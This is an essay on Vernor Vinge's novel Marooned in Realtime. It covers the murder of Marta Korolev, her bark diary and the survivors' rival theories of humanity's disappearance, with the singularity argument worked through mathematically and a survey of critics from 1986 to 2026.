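Yelén hires Brierson because he was a policeman when murder was still common, and because she read all about him when she was young. Much of this reputation is his son's doing. Billy was a child when Brierson last saw him, and he grew up to be a policeman and then a writer. As Jo Walton recounts in Reactor, he published a series of books with his father as the detective hero, so everyone born later believes that Brierson was a great detective, which he never was. The case that ended with a suspect bobbling him was a routine theft, and he had thought the job about as dangerous as staying at home. (The jump lasted a thousand centuries according to the novel's text, rather than the ten thousand years in some summaries.)

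Wil Brierson is a better detective than Yelén expected. At their first meeting he demands a complete copy of the diary Marta must have kept during her years alone, though nobody has told him it exists. Yelén asks what diary he means, then refuses to let him pry into Marta's private life. She gives way when he threatens to drop the case and to ask Lu to do the same.

Yelén's list of suspects leaves out the low-techs, who lack the skill to have done it, and has seven entries if the Robinsons count as one:

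- the Robinsons, who want the colonists for themselves;
- Juan Chanson, an archaeologist who has spent centuries interviewing travellers about the disappearance;
- Monica Raines, an artist who paints and films the natural world and expects the colony to die out;
- Philippe Genet, whose estate stands above the town near Chanson's;
- Tunç Blumenthal, the last of them to leave civilization;
- Jason Mudge, another of the high-techs;
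- Della Lu, whom Yelén picks to help Brierson because she has never taken part in the colony's quarrels.

Brierson also counts Yelén herself as a suspect. In his experience most murders happened at home, and Yelén had reason to be jealous. On the night of the party, Marta rested her head on his shoulder. He kept his hands still, but Yelén knows about it and resents him. She could also have overridden any of the safeguards. The roundabout method does not clear her, because a direct killing would have made her the obvious suspect.

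Yelén also behaves suspiciously. She wants everyone else in stasis at once while she stays behind at the scene. Tammy, whom the Robinsons have left as a hostage while they flee the solar system, says outright that Yelén is the murderer and will use the time to plant evidence. Brierson therefore gets Lu to stay and collect her own evidence. Yelén puts up with Lu for nine months, then spends a century alone, retracing Marta's travels and cataloguing what she finds. She also studies Marta's profession to try to do both their jobs. When the Peacers come out of stasis about five thousand years later, Yelén is gentler and less sure of herself. She lets them build a separate town nine hundred kilometres away across the sea, which she would never have allowed before.

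Brierson questions the high-techs in person, starting with the least likely suspect. Raines is on the island of California, watching birds that throw stones at a heap of twigs until a spark sets the brush alight, then eat whatever the fire has roasted. She says she would have left long ago if Yelén had not threatened to drop her bobble into the Sun. Lu concludes that Raines owns too little equipment to have committed the sabotage. Brierson drops her as a suspect, but he now worries that a biologist who wants the human race gone could release a slow-acting disease if the colony ever looked like succeeding.

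### Two million words on bark

Marta began her diary on the 181st day and addressed every entry to Lelya, a pet name for Yelén. She wrote on the soft inner bark of trees, with a reed pen and ink made from berries, and stored the pages under heaps of stones. The first batch rotted, and Yelén's machines had to recover the words from chemical traces of the ink. In all, Marta wrote more than two million words. She recorded events in the early entries and filled the late ones with drawings, essays and poems.

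The diary is limited as evidence because Marta did not see who marooned her and, as she points out, all the clues were inside the bobbles with everyone else. She lists the separate faults that would all have had to occur by accident to leave her outside, keep every robot inside and change the length of the jump, and concludes that only sabotage could explain them. The only lead she can offer is the Robinsons' party. Brierson finds it easier to trust his feeling that Yelén is innocent after she hands over the diary, which Lu has checked for tampering.

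Walton calls the diary the key to who murdered Marta, and it could be even if Yelén is right that it names nobody. Marta had forty years to think about her own murder, a chance victims normally don't get, and a killer who knows she wrote two million words cannot be certain what a good reader will find in them.

Brierson can't resist searching Marta's diary for mentions of himself, and the first passage he finds is one he would rather not have read. Writing in her thirty-eighth year alone, Marta begs Yelén not to waste her life on solving the mystery and suggests giving the job to the low-tech policeman, whose name she can't remember. Yelén had read the diary before she sent for Brierson, so the suggestion may well be why he has the case. He had been proud of his restraint on the bench that night and had thought about it ever since. Only weeks have passed for him, but Marta was writing decades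 after that night. He asks himself whether he would remember her name after forty years, and is sure that he would.

Vinge had been looking since his schooldays for a way to write about an amplified mind, and he found a manageable one in Marta, who has lost her machines and remembers what they did for her. High-techs wear headbands that connect their brains to their machines, and they think with the machines' help from childhood on. Marta writes that without her headband her mind is slow, that she knows only what is in her own head, and that she sees with one pair of eyes, fixed in one place, in a narrow band of light. She can hardly believe that people once spent their whole lives in such a lobotomized state, which is the ordinary human condition.

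Marta manages without them. She is lonely and often frightened, and she makes jokes, complains about the pen and worries about the colony. In an interview with SFmag (2012), Vinge named Marta and Ravna Bergsndot, from his later novels, as the two characters closest to him. He said that both "truly and with some effectiveness try to do good things" and bring quarrelsome people together. Marta appears alive in only a couple of chapters, so the reader learns most of this from her diary.

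### The killer and the other monster

In the last part of the novel, Brierson makes the killer think he is getting close, and the killer responds by taking control of every high-tech's machines except Lu's. Yelén had assured Brierson that the murderer exploited a single flaw, which she had repaired. But the infiltration that Lu had thought unlikely was real, and it went far beyond the Korolevs' system. Losing control of their machines leaves the high-techs with almost nothing, because the machines fight their battles for them. The machines bobble and unbobble themselves, decide from moment to moment how long to stay in stasis, and may carry on a single fight for thousands of years.

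The stolen forces attack together. Lu, who has the most advanced equipment after thousands of years of exploring alone, beats them. The battle destroys much of what the colony owns and kills about half the people left alive, leaving roughly 150, fewer than lived in the town before the Peacers joined it.

The killer is Juan Chanson. He is certain that aliens exterminated the human race and has come to believe that they are still at work among the survivors, so he thinks of himself as humanity's defender. If he had believed that humanity destroyed itself or turned into something greater, he would have had no hidden enemy to fight. Brierson can prove what Chanson did without settling whether Chanson is right about the aliens, because the belief is his motive whether or not it is true. Vinge shows this motive openly at the Robinsons' party, where Chanson tells a circle of guests that they must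 stand guard at the edge of the solar system. Brierson has heard the speech before and wanders off to watch the dancing.

Brierson also exposes a second criminal, Philippe Genet, who had no part in Marta's death. The Korolevs had never meant to rely on three hundred parents alone, so they had brought a bank of zygotes (fertilized eggs), which would have added far more genetic diversity than the Peacers could. Genet secretly sabotaged the bank and the Korolevs' medical equipment, while hiding his own zygote bank and the machines to bring the zygotes to term. If the colony had failed to grow by itself, he alone could have decided who would be born and who would raise them. While running for his life, Brierson gets hold of the hidden bank through good planning and a fair amount of luck. The bank makes it possible to restore the human race after the losses in the battle.

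Yelén decides Chanson's punishment and, like the courts of Brierson's time, fits it to the crime. Those courts had a special sentence for people who bobbled others into the far future. They left supplies and a record of the trial beside the victim's bobble, then bobbled the criminal so that he would come out shortly after the victim. Yelén leaves Chanson behind in realtime, alone on Earth.

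## What happened to humanity: the clues and the rival theories

Brierson has far less evidence about humanity's disappearance than about Marta's murder. His sources are ruins that other people saw long ago, the memories of a few hundred travellers, and the machines they brought with them, which turn out to be the best evidence.

### Ruins, silence and an empty Solar System

According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, the main characters all came out of stasis some time after 2250 and found Earth's cities empty and in ruins. Ruins show that people stopped maintaining the buildings, but not why. Pripyat, the town where the Chernobyl workers lived, was evacuated in an afternoon in 1986 with its buildings intact, and part of a school there collapsed within twenty years. To tell an attack from a departure, an investigator would have to look for bodies and blast damage soon after people disappeared.

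By the time of the murder, fifty million years have wiped away every vestige of civilization, as Raulerson (2013) notes in the *Introduction* to *Singularities*. Tropedia's *Across Realtime*, a fan wiki page, lists the failure of human works to last among the novel's plot points. The townspeople therefore depend on what the earliest arrivals recorded or told somebody. Juan Chanson, who did much of the questioning, was convinced that he already knew what had happened to humanity. He also broke into the other high-techs' systems, so he could have altered their records. A careful detective would discount anything that only Chanson had seen.

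Nobody seems to have left a message, which is odd because people in the 23rd century must have known about the travellers in stasis. Courts had once left supplies and records beside victims' bobbles, and a society that planned its own departure could have left the travellers something similar. Perhaps it did, and the message rotted. Otherwise, people either had no time to write one or no longer cared about the travellers.

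Any explanation also has to account for disappearances beyond Earth. The Fantasy Book Cafe review of *Marooned in Realtime* points out that the missing billions lived throughout the Solar System. Animals stayed behind, including monkeys that fish off the Korolevs' beaches, so whatever removed humans spared some of their close relatives.

Readers disagree about the date. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, puts the novel's singularity shortly after 2210, and Varga puts the disappearance in the middle of the 23rd century. Both could be nearly right if the last witness left around 2210 and the first traveller came back around 2250, which would leave about forty years that no one witnessed.

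### The last to leave

Each traveller's equipment is a sample of the technology that existed when they left. Travellers may lie or misremember, but nobody who left in 2150 can produce a machine from 2200. Putting the equipment in date order shows how fast technology was changing.

The comparison could be misleading, since a rich traveller might have bought better equipment. A reader commenting on Walton's review in Reactor remembered an episode that deals with this, but warned that the details might be wrong. One couple expected an apocalypse and spent their life savings on the most advanced equipment they could buy. Another couple left a few months later, as if for a weekend's camping, with supplies from a neighbourhood store. The second couple's equipment was vastly superior, and the first couple hated them for it. If the reader has this roughly right, a few months of technological progress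 improved equipment more than the first couple's life savings could.

The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a chapter from Stewart Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now*, describes what the survivors reconstruct of the final period. Innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, and then "the record stopped."

Another clue is how quickly people's interests changed. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* recounts that in the early 23rd century, a group of people with slightly enhanced minds worked out how to distil antimatter directly from the Sun and build a time machine. Two years later, people with slightly better minds than theirs found these projects boring. The Korolevs had left by then, so only the last few travellers could remember this change, and Tunç Blumenthal was the last to leave.

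Antimatter is the most concentrated fuel that physics allows. One gram of it, meeting a gram of ordinary matter, releases about as much energy as 43,000 tons of TNT, or nearly three Hiroshima bombs. People who could draw it from the Sun had solved any energy problem that Brierson could describe. Their successors might have been bored because the work had become easy, as adults are bored by long division, which would mean only that the same kind of progress had sped up. They might also have been bored because they now wanted something that antimatter and time machines could not help them get. Only the second reason suggests that their aims were moving beyond what Brierson could understand, and the story of the two projects does not show which reason is right.

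Blumenthal is the survivors' best witness, but he is also a murder suspect, and nobody else in town can confirm what he remembers of the last months. Della Lu shares his view of what happened, but she was in deep space at the time, so her agreement adds no evidence. Blumenthal can still hold a conversation with a 21st-century policeman, which suggests that he was less advanced than the brightest people of his day and may not have understood them very well.

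### An enemy from outside

Chanson believes that aliens exterminated humanity, and his theory is more credible than he is. It explains why people disappeared from the whole Solar System and left no message. It also explains why only the people in bobbles survived, since no weapon could reach them. The monkeys' survival fits too, because an enemy who wanted the planet, or just wanted the humans gone, would have had no reason to kill them.

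Against this, nobody has found an alien. A traveller is safe only until the bobble bursts, and travellers have been coming out for fifty million years. An enemy capable of killing billions could have picked them off one at a time. Chanson answers that the aliens are still at work among the survivors, in hiding. Once he says that, no discovery can count against him, because he can explain every quiet century as cunning. (What Lu found among the stars suits him no better than it suits his opponents.)

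The date of the disappearance is also a problem for Chanson's theory. If aliens could have arrived at any time in the roughly eight thousand years that people have lived in cities, the chance that they came in one particular period of forty years is half of one per cent. Yet humanity vanished just when its technology was changing fastest. Chanson could fairly reply that the aliens came because they noticed a rival, but that makes the acceleration the cause of the disappearance, which is most of what Blumenthal thinks. Any attacker who could defeat people with solar antimatter would also have had to be well ahead of them, so Chanson's theory, too, requires minds beyond the survivors' understanding, although they belong to another species.

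Raulerson finds the alien theory "paranoid and rather too pessimistic for Vinge's liking". This is probably true of Vinge. But an author's temperament is only a reason to expect a certain ending, not evidence of what happened on Earth in the novel.

### War, plague and ecological ruin

Monica Raines, who would be happy to see the colony fail, thinks humanity destroyed itself. In her view, people behaved as they had before but with better weapons, so her theory doesn't require alien visitors or a new kind of mind.

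Raulerson and Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, both say that the novel dismisses this idea because human beings are too resilient for a nuclear war to wipe them out. The novel's history supports the claim of resilience, since people recovered from the war and plagues of 1997. Vinge made a similar observation about real history in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where he said that even the Black Death "makes barely a nick" in the long record of population and technology.

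But people survived the 1997 war because the weapons of the time weren't powerful enough to kill everyone. The machines of a few high-tech households are enough to kill half the colony, even with Lu there to stop them. If weapons keep improving, a species may survive a hundred wars and still be wiped out by the next. Anyone who argues from past survival has to explain why 2230 would have been like 1350, since the case for a singularity is that 2230 would have been unlike any earlier time.

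Ecological ruin fits the clues less well. It is slow, so the last travellers to leave should have seen it coming. It would also have spared the settlements beyond Earth, and people who could take antimatter from the Sun had the means to clean up polluted rivers. Still, a reader may feel that the novel never treats the theory fairly, since its advocate is a misanthropic bird-watcher. In *What if you missed the Singularity?*, an otherwise favourable reader's review, Wopperer complains that the book dismisses an ecological outlook "a little too quick".

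Among the ways people might have destroyed themselves, an artificial disease fits the clues best. It could have killed every human while sparing the monkeys and leaving the cities to fall down on their own. A slow-acting disease could have reached the farthest settlement before anyone on Earth felt ill, and Brierson fears such a disease from Raines. The difficulty is that the medicine of the time, which could hold off old age, would have had to fail everywhere.

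### The Second Coming

Jason Mudge says that Christ returned and took humanity away, and that he missed it because he was in his bobble. Many Christians expect a Rapture, in which God lifts believers out of the world, and an Earth suddenly without people looks rather like the result of one.

The Earth looks too empty for Mudge's theory of the Rapture. In the usual version, the Rapture takes the faithful and leaves everybody else behind, so the travellers should have found many unbelievers. Mudge would have to say that God took the saved and the damned together, but then the empty Earth would not favour his theory over any other.

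The town considers only Mudge a crank, but he and Blumenthal have similar theories. Both hold that everyone went somewhere better, leaving no bodies, and that the people who remain can't understand where. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry calls the usual outcome of a singularity "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism", and repeats a joke from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), "the Rapture for nerds". The resemblance doesn't refute Blumenthal, who can point to a technological trend documented by machines of known date, while Mudge relies on scripture. But the trend ends before the disappearance, so Blumenthal needs an argument to connect the two.

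### The argument from extrapolation

Vinge gives the argument in a speech that Raulerson and Stephens both quote. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. For two thousand years almost every measure of progress grew exponentially. People who extended the trends got results that seemed absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the Moon, and the results came true.
2. Intelligence is the basis of all progress, and by 2200 people could increase intelligence itself.
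3. By the middle of the 23rd century, people could therefore achieve any goal "you can state objectively, without internal contradictions".
4. Fifty years after that, people would still have had goals and would still have been striving, but for things that the survivors could not understand.

The speaker concludes that it is absurd to call this time the Extinction, and calls it a singularity instead.

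The speaker states as fact what people could do by 2200, but introduces the powers of 2250 with the words "my guess", so only the account of the enhanced minds is testimony and the rest is inference. The guess puts the incomprehensible goals around 2300, but the first travellers to come back, some time after 2250, found nobody. Either progress was faster than the speaker supposes, which the two boring projects make plausible, or humanity disappeared while the survivors could still have understood its goals. The second possibility would fit Raines's view well.

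A common objection to trends applies to the opening claim about two thousand years of progress. Broderick raises it, although he expects a singularity, when he asks whether exponential curves are just "artifacts", arbitrary lines through points that measure quite different things. Stephens makes a related objection to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who plots the great events of evolution and technology on one accelerating curve. Kurzweil chooses which events count, and he can leave wider gaps between them the farther back he goes. Vinge's speaker also chooses which events to mention, including supersonic flight and the Moon landings. Both are points on the curve of how fast people can travel, which in the real world has been nearly flat since the Apollo programme ended.

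### Twenty years, ten years, five

The speech claims exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date, but the word "singularity" suggests a curve that does. Stephens describes it as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve keeps approaching but never touches.

Suppose that technology doubles every 20 years. If its level today is 1, then after t years it is

2^(t/20)

This is 32 after one century and 1,024 after two. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at any given date.

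Now suppose that each doubling makes the next one twice as fast, because better minds are doing the research. The first takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5, and so on. The total time is

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 40 years

The sum never passes 40 because each doubling uses up half of the time that remains. After 20 years there are 20 left, after 30 there are 10, and after 35 there are 5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the forty years, and a smooth curve through them has the level

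40 / (40 − t)

At t = 40 this requires division by zero, so the formula gives no answer. That is a singularity in the mathematician's sense.

| Years from now | Doubling every 20 years | Each doubling twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 39.9 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 40 | 4 | no value |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first twenty years. At 39 years the second is ten times as high as the first, and at 40 years it is undefined.

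Brand's description, in which the time between innovations shrinks from years to days, fits either curve, though it sounds more like the second. If an innovation is a step of fixed size, the steps also come faster under steady exponential growth, because the same percentage of a larger total is a larger amount. Going from one innovation a year to one a day is a 365-fold increase, which takes about 170 years with a doubling every 20 years and 38 years on the accelerating schedule. To tell the curves apart, the survivors would have to know how long the change took, and their sequence of dated machines is one of the few things they could use to work that out.

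No real quantity can become infinite, so something must bend the second curve before then. Broderick reports that in a 1995 talk to computer scientists in San Diego, Vinge conceded that exponential growth in any single process must level off. But Vinge argued that technology consists of many such processes, and that as one slows down another takes over. Broderick (2012) describes the same pattern, with each S-shaped curve replacing the last as it flattens, and "opacity" at the end. Dan Clemmensen, another forecaster whom Broderick quotes, expects growth faster than exponential. He says this is "not actually a mathematical singularity" but thinks the distinction makes no practical difference.

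For the purposes of the novel he is right, because the argument only needs progress to pass the limit of what the survivors can follow, and that limit is finite. If, purely for illustration, they can no longer follow technology once it reaches a thousand times its starting level, steady doubling every 20 years passes that limit in about 200 years, and the accelerating schedule does so two weeks before the forty years are up. Similarly, the 1993 essay in which Vinge defined his term describes a singularity as a point "where our old models must be discarded", and a model can fail long before anything becomes infinite.

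The illustration assumes that understanding fails beyond some point on a single scale, which nobody has shown. Brierson might still understand a technology a thousand times more powerful if someone explained it well. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about intelligence.

### From incomprehensible to alive

Even if all of this is right and the survivors can't understand what came after 2250, it doesn't follow that anyone lived through it. Raulerson takes this doubtful step in his paraphrase of the novel: human beings could not have simply died off, so "logically, they could only have transcended". Stephens follows him, and both suggest ways it could have happened, such as minds turned into software and beamed into space. The speech contains none of these suggestions and doesn't prove that humanity transcended. If extrapolation breaks down at a certain date, a forecaster before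 that date can't say whether humanity survived it.

Technological progress has been unpredictable before without people disappearing. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues half seriously that the singularity has already happened and that people call it the industrial revolution. Technology grew exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it far, and human life changed beyond recognition. He says it was over by the end of 1918. The survivors therefore need something more than unpredictable progress to explain why the Earth is empty.

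The powers that the speech attributes to the people of 2250 make matters worse. If people could achieve any goal they could state objectively and without contradiction, somebody could kill everyone. Somebody else could have the equally consistent goal of keeping everyone alive, and the two cannot both succeed. The claim that people could achieve any consistent goal can therefore hold only for a humanity that agreed on its goals, or for whoever won. Solar antimatter, for example, shows how far people had come, but as an explosive it would also have supported Raines's theory better than any bomb of 1997.

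Outside the novel, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge warned that an extreme rise in destructive potential would probably be disastrous for civilization, and that catastrophes able to end it were "still out there". According to Broderick, Vinge acknowledged in 1995 that exponential growth often ends in collapse, as when animals breed beyond what their land can feed. His 1993 essay includes the physical extinction of the human race among the possible consequences of greater-than-human minds. A singularity could therefore have led to extinction, if the new minds killed the old ones deliberately or by accident, and the survivors would have found the same empty cities.

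Raulerson describes the novel as rejecting rival theories one by one until only one remains. That method works for the murder, where Yelén can list every suspect, but not for the disappearance, because nobody can list every way for a civilization to end, especially one with abilities that the investigators don't understand.

A defender of transcendence has a stronger case arguing that it is the most likely explanation than trying to prove it. The best evidence is the absence of refugees. Anyone in the novel with a bobble generator and a moment's warning can get out of reach of any weapon. A war on the scale that Raines needs would have driven many people into stasis, and some of them would have come out later and described it. A slow disease would have done the same, because the sick would have jumped ahead in the hope of a cure. Yet Blumenthal, the last of the survivors to enter stasis,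 did so before the disappearance. The defender can argue that nobody fled because there was no danger.

Critics have two answers. The first is that someone may have been waiting for the people who ran when their bobbles burst. That pursuer would have had to outlast humanity, as aliens or human-built machines could have. The second answer is harder to rebut. If people left of their own accord, some of them should have refused. Billions of people have never all agreed on anything, and even the survivors include hobbyists, investors, a prophet and a president. Since nobody stayed behind, the change either took the unwilling too or made everyone willing. Perhaps people had become so closely linked that they no longer had separate opinions about it. That would explain why nobody stayed, but it would also make it much less clear that the individuals Blumenthal knew survived.

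## Why the novel gives no answer: Vinge's reasons and the critics

Vinge ends the novel without settling the survivors' argument about why humanity disappeared, though a single discovery in the last chapter, such as a buried message or a traveller who had seen the event, could have done so. He was interested in the question, which Varga says prompted him to write the novel. He also gave his opinion about the real future in the one-page afterword.

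### A prediction in the afterword

Stewart Brand, in his chapter for the Long Now Foundation, writes that Vinge used the afterword to predict a real singularity within his readers' lifetimes. (Brand dates the afterword to 1985, a year before the book came out, which may be when Vinge wrote it.)

The novel puts the event much later. A reader who was twenty in 1986 and lived to ninety would die in 2056, at least 150 years before humanity disappears in the novel. The plot needs the extra time because Brierson, the Korolevs and Blumenthal come from three different centuries, and the inequality between low-techs and high-techs, which causes much of the trouble in the colony, depends on how many years apart they left. On the afterword's schedule, they would all have left within a few decades of one another.

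The two dates are compatible because Vinge's early date assumes a world that avoids major catastrophes. In a remark that Jo Walton quotes in *A Finite Future* (2011), he said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, "barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war". The novel's history includes a catastrophe on that scale, with the war and plagues of 1997 and half a century of dictatorship. In a line that Stephens quotes from his 1993 essay, Vinge had given a similar date, expecting the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

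Vinge was more guarded when he spoke to computing professionals. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) told them not to accept any "single grand projection" and described four possible futures: semiconductors fail everywhere and computing ends, hardware stops improving, the singularity happens, or governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. He thought the singularity was the most likely of the non-disastrous futures.

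In the afterword, Vinge endorses one of the novel's rival theories. He is writing about the real Earth, so his endorsement doesn't establish what happened on the fictional one, but a reader who has just finished the novel will probably take it as the answer.

### What a human narrator can report

Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write about a superhuman mind, and Vinge spent decades explaining why, usually through comparisons with animals. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, he compared the singularity to the rise of humans within the animal kingdom and said things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he said that events after it are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. He introduced his 2005 notes on software after the singularity with the words "a tadpole speculates on wetlands management".

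A writer who accepts the novel's premise can't explain why the missing people left. If Vinge had added a chapter in which they told Brierson their reasons, and Brierson understood, those reasons would not have been beyond him, and the survivors who talk of a singularity would have been wrong about it. If Brierson couldn't understand, Vinge would have had to print an explanation that no reader could follow either.

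Vinge's premise prevented him from explaining why humanity disappeared, but he chose not to reveal whether it survived. A dog that sees its family drive away knows they have gone, even if it has no idea what a holiday is. Similarly, Della Lu could have found a trail of ships leading out of the Solar System, or billions of graves, and Brierson would have understood at once whether humanity had lived or died.

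Stephens calls the murder and the disappearance two linked "locked-room" mysteries, after detective stories in which somebody dies in a room that nobody could have entered or left. Brierson can solve the murder partly because a policeman from any century can imagine what a man as frightened as Chanson might do. He would have to imagine what people wanted once they had grown bored with time machines to solve the disappearance the same way.

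But investigators explain plenty of deaths that have no motive, such as those from an earthquake or a plague. If a disaster like these had emptied the Earth, Vinge could have let Brierson find a crater or a doctor's notes that showed it. The defence of Vinge's silence works only if superhuman minds were responsible, so it assumes the answer he declined to confirm. A reader who notices this can take the silence as a clue that they were.

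Vinge doesn't seem to have regarded the ending as a weakness. In 2012 he chose this novel as the place to start reading him.

### Nobody left a note

Some readers found the lack of an answer evasive. Jon Mountjoy, who reviewed the two collected novels on Goodreads in 2007, gave the second two stars out of five. When the characters first described the singularity, he thought "surely the rest of humanity would have been left a sign/path". He reports that Vinge apologizes for this in the afterword, but says even the apology doesn't save the book.

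The flatworm comparison doesn't answer Mountjoy's point. People who could not explain their reasons to Brierson could still have told him that they were alive, and if they were as powerful as the survivors suppose, they could have made the message last. Unless they no longer cared about the travellers, the end must have come too quickly for them to leave one.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which takes a few days or even hours. He said that a hard takeoff "sounds tailor made for nightmares", whereas a soft one might leave time to plan and to create good feeling with the new minds. A hard takeoff would best explain why nobody wrote anything down, but it would also make it less likely that the event was a happy one.

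The novel can also be criticized on grounds of craft, because declaring its most interesting event incomprehensible spares Vinge the work of inventing it. In the same talk, Vinge called it "nearly impossible" to write a fun story about characters who are slipping beyond human understanding, though he singled out Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as one of the most interesting attempts. He said many writers of hard science fiction felt that they had to address the singularity, if only to explain why they could keep it "at least partially offstage". Vinge's own novel keeps it offstage, and Blumenthal, the character who reports on it, left before it happened.

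Other readers liked that Vinge gives no answer. Mark Young, also on Goodreads, wrote in 2014 that Vinge "wisely" does not explain where humanity went or how. Young accepts that technology will make people very different by the end of this century, but he doesn't believe that they will give up bodies or stop preferring planets. By not naming a destination, Vinge gives readers like Young nothing definite to reject, but he also makes the idea behind the story harder to test.

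### Reviewers from 1986 to 2026

The first reviewers disagreed about whether the novel worked as a murder mystery. Kirkus Reviews enjoyed the "good old-fashioned murder-mystery" and called the novel easily Vinge's best work. Publishers Weekly called it "a bust" as a mystery, largely because only a few central characters were more than stick figures. That is a serious fault in a story whose detective has to weigh motives. Raines and Mudge, for instance, have one obsession each and not much else. Vinge offers a clever explanation, which Young noticed, though it doesn't make these characters more enjoyable to read about. So many of the late travellers are obsessives that Brierson suspects nobody could keep going through centuries of life without some such mania.

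Publishers Weekly preferred Marta's diary and the "hotly contested" question of the disappearance. Its reviewer unintentionally answered that question by asking what had caused "man's extinction", as Kirkus had by using the word "Singularity". Vinge's characters argue over both "extinction" and "Singularity".

Varga's review, in the newsletter of the society that gave the novel its Prometheus Award, suggests what appealed to libertarian readers. She had been disappointed when the victorious rebels of *The Peace War* spoke fondly of the old United States government, and she found nothing like that in the sequel. She quotes Brierson asking himself whether any situation could be so weird that he would advocate government. The award is better evidence of the voters' opinion of the novel's politics than of their opinion of its ending, although Varga herself found the disappearance the most interesting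 part of the book.

Walton read the novel in 1987, when it came out in Britain, and thought the singularity was a terrific invention that might be good for two or three stories. She recalled in Reactor (2008) that she was "astonished" to read in the afterword that Vinge claimed to believe in it, because she had thought the idea too obviously silly for anyone to believe.

Walton argues against the singularity on the grounds that inventions improve quickly for a time and then level off. Somebody in 1950 could have noticed that top speeds had gone from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century, and concluded that people would travel faster than light by 1983. In 2008 people were still flying in jets only slightly faster than those of 1950. Walton thought that computers, too, had improved only incrementally since 1987.

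By the measure that engineers use, she was badly wrong about computers. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and over those twenty-one years that comes to ten and a half doublings, or a 1,400-fold increase. But she was judging what computers did for the people who used them, and Vinge had a formula for her complaint. His 2005 talk includes a half-joking counterpoint to Moore's law, which holds that the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. If the hardware's power after t years is

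2^(t/2)

then its logarithm is proportional to t. Every doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so exponential growth in chips produces only slow and steady progress for the user. Vinge listed this among the symptoms of the future in which progress levels off, and he had already set a novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), thousands of years into such a future. He could imagine that Walton was right. Her evidence stops in 2008, however, and computers have changed a good deal more since then than jets have.

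She wrote that she wouldn't have minded what other people believed if it had not been "doing harm to SF". Writers now felt obliged either to describe people who by definition could not be described or to explain why no singularity had occurred. She compared this with Ursula Le Guin's Gethenians, who have a gender only once a month but have not led anyone to conclude that writing about men and women is no longer allowed.

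Readers argued about this in the comments on *Singularity and Its Discontent*, a post on the physicist Chad Orzel's blog (Orzel, 2008). One replied that science fiction always has some question of this sort, and that writers in the 1950s and 60s had to explain how the world would get to 2000 without a nuclear war. Another accused Walton of attacking a straw man. That charge has some merit, because she describes the singularity as progress so fast that something incomprehensible happens, and leaves out the smarter minds on which Vinge's version depends. But her worry about the genre was at least partly justified, since Vinge had also noticed how many writers felt obliged to account for the singularity.

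Walton exempted Vinge from the damage and credited him with at least two masterpieces written under this constraint. *A Finite Future* says he had spent the twenty-five years since *Marooned in Realtime* thinking up ways to prevent the singularity so that he could write about people in spaceships. The introduction to an interview in *Reason* similarly observes that his work before *Rainbows End* (2006) had escaped the singularity's transformations "one way or another".

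By 2008 she was rereading the novel for Marta's diary and felt that the plot, the ideas and the other characters had all worn fairly thin. She was warmer in her 2009 Reactor review, but still said that the diary was what made the book so re-readable. Publishers Weekly had also picked out the diary in its first review. Marta has lost her machines and writes with only an ordinary human mind, so the diary's appeal gives some support to Vinge's decision not to depict what lies beyond the singularity.

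Academic critics came later and were less interested in the murder. Raulerson begins his 2013 book with this novel, in a part called "Naked Singularities". In physics, a naked singularity has no event horizon, so an outside observer could see it, whereas Vinge's survivors can't see theirs. Raulerson has Vinge dismiss the rival theories with mocking lines, such as "Tree-hugging nonsense!" for the ecological one. This is a caricature, but it rightly attributes the verdict to Vinge rather than to the survivors' evidence.

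Two years later, Stephens agrees with Raulerson that humanity transcended, but adds that the characters can't say what became of it. He disagrees with Walton about whether the singularity harmed science fiction. He thinks it was no "genre-killer", because novelists such as Stross treated it as a flexible metaphor and didn't feel they had to believe in it.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives two slightly different accounts of the disappearance. Its entry on Vinge, last updated in January 2026, says that "an evolving humanity" left the Earth behind like an abandoned playground, and finds "Vinge's usual coldness" in the story's background. Another passage says only that "it is implied" that the singularity took place. The publisher's description of the two-novel collection on Goodreads quotes the line about the playground, so some people encounter the explanation that humanity evolved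 before reading any Vinge.

After Vinge died in March 2024, writers mostly remembered him for the idea of the singularity and for his later books. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the philosopher Max More recalls that the long-term perspective of *Marooned in Realtime* fascinated him when he read it in 1989. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Vico's Singularity* on Programmable Mutter, expected people to remember Vinge for his arguments about the singularity. He describes a choice he calls Vinge's Fork, in which either uncontrollable artificial intelligence crushes human civilization or humanity joins with artificial intelligence and flourishes among the stars. Farrell was writing about Silicon Valley, but the novel's survivors face a similar choice about whether humanity's disappearance was an Extinction or a transcendence.

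### How open is the ending?

Readers still disagree about whether the novel leaves the cause of the disappearance open. The Los Angeles Review of Books article "Rainbows End" says that the travellers "discover they have missed the technological singularity". A reader who reviewed the book for Worlds Without End in April 2025 wrote that no one is sure whether the cause was war, an alien invasion or a singularity.

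Both can find support in the speech about extrapolation, where the speaker offers only a "guess" about people's final powers but then says flatly that "It was a Singularity". Nobody in the novel proves him right, but his speech is better than any his opponents make.

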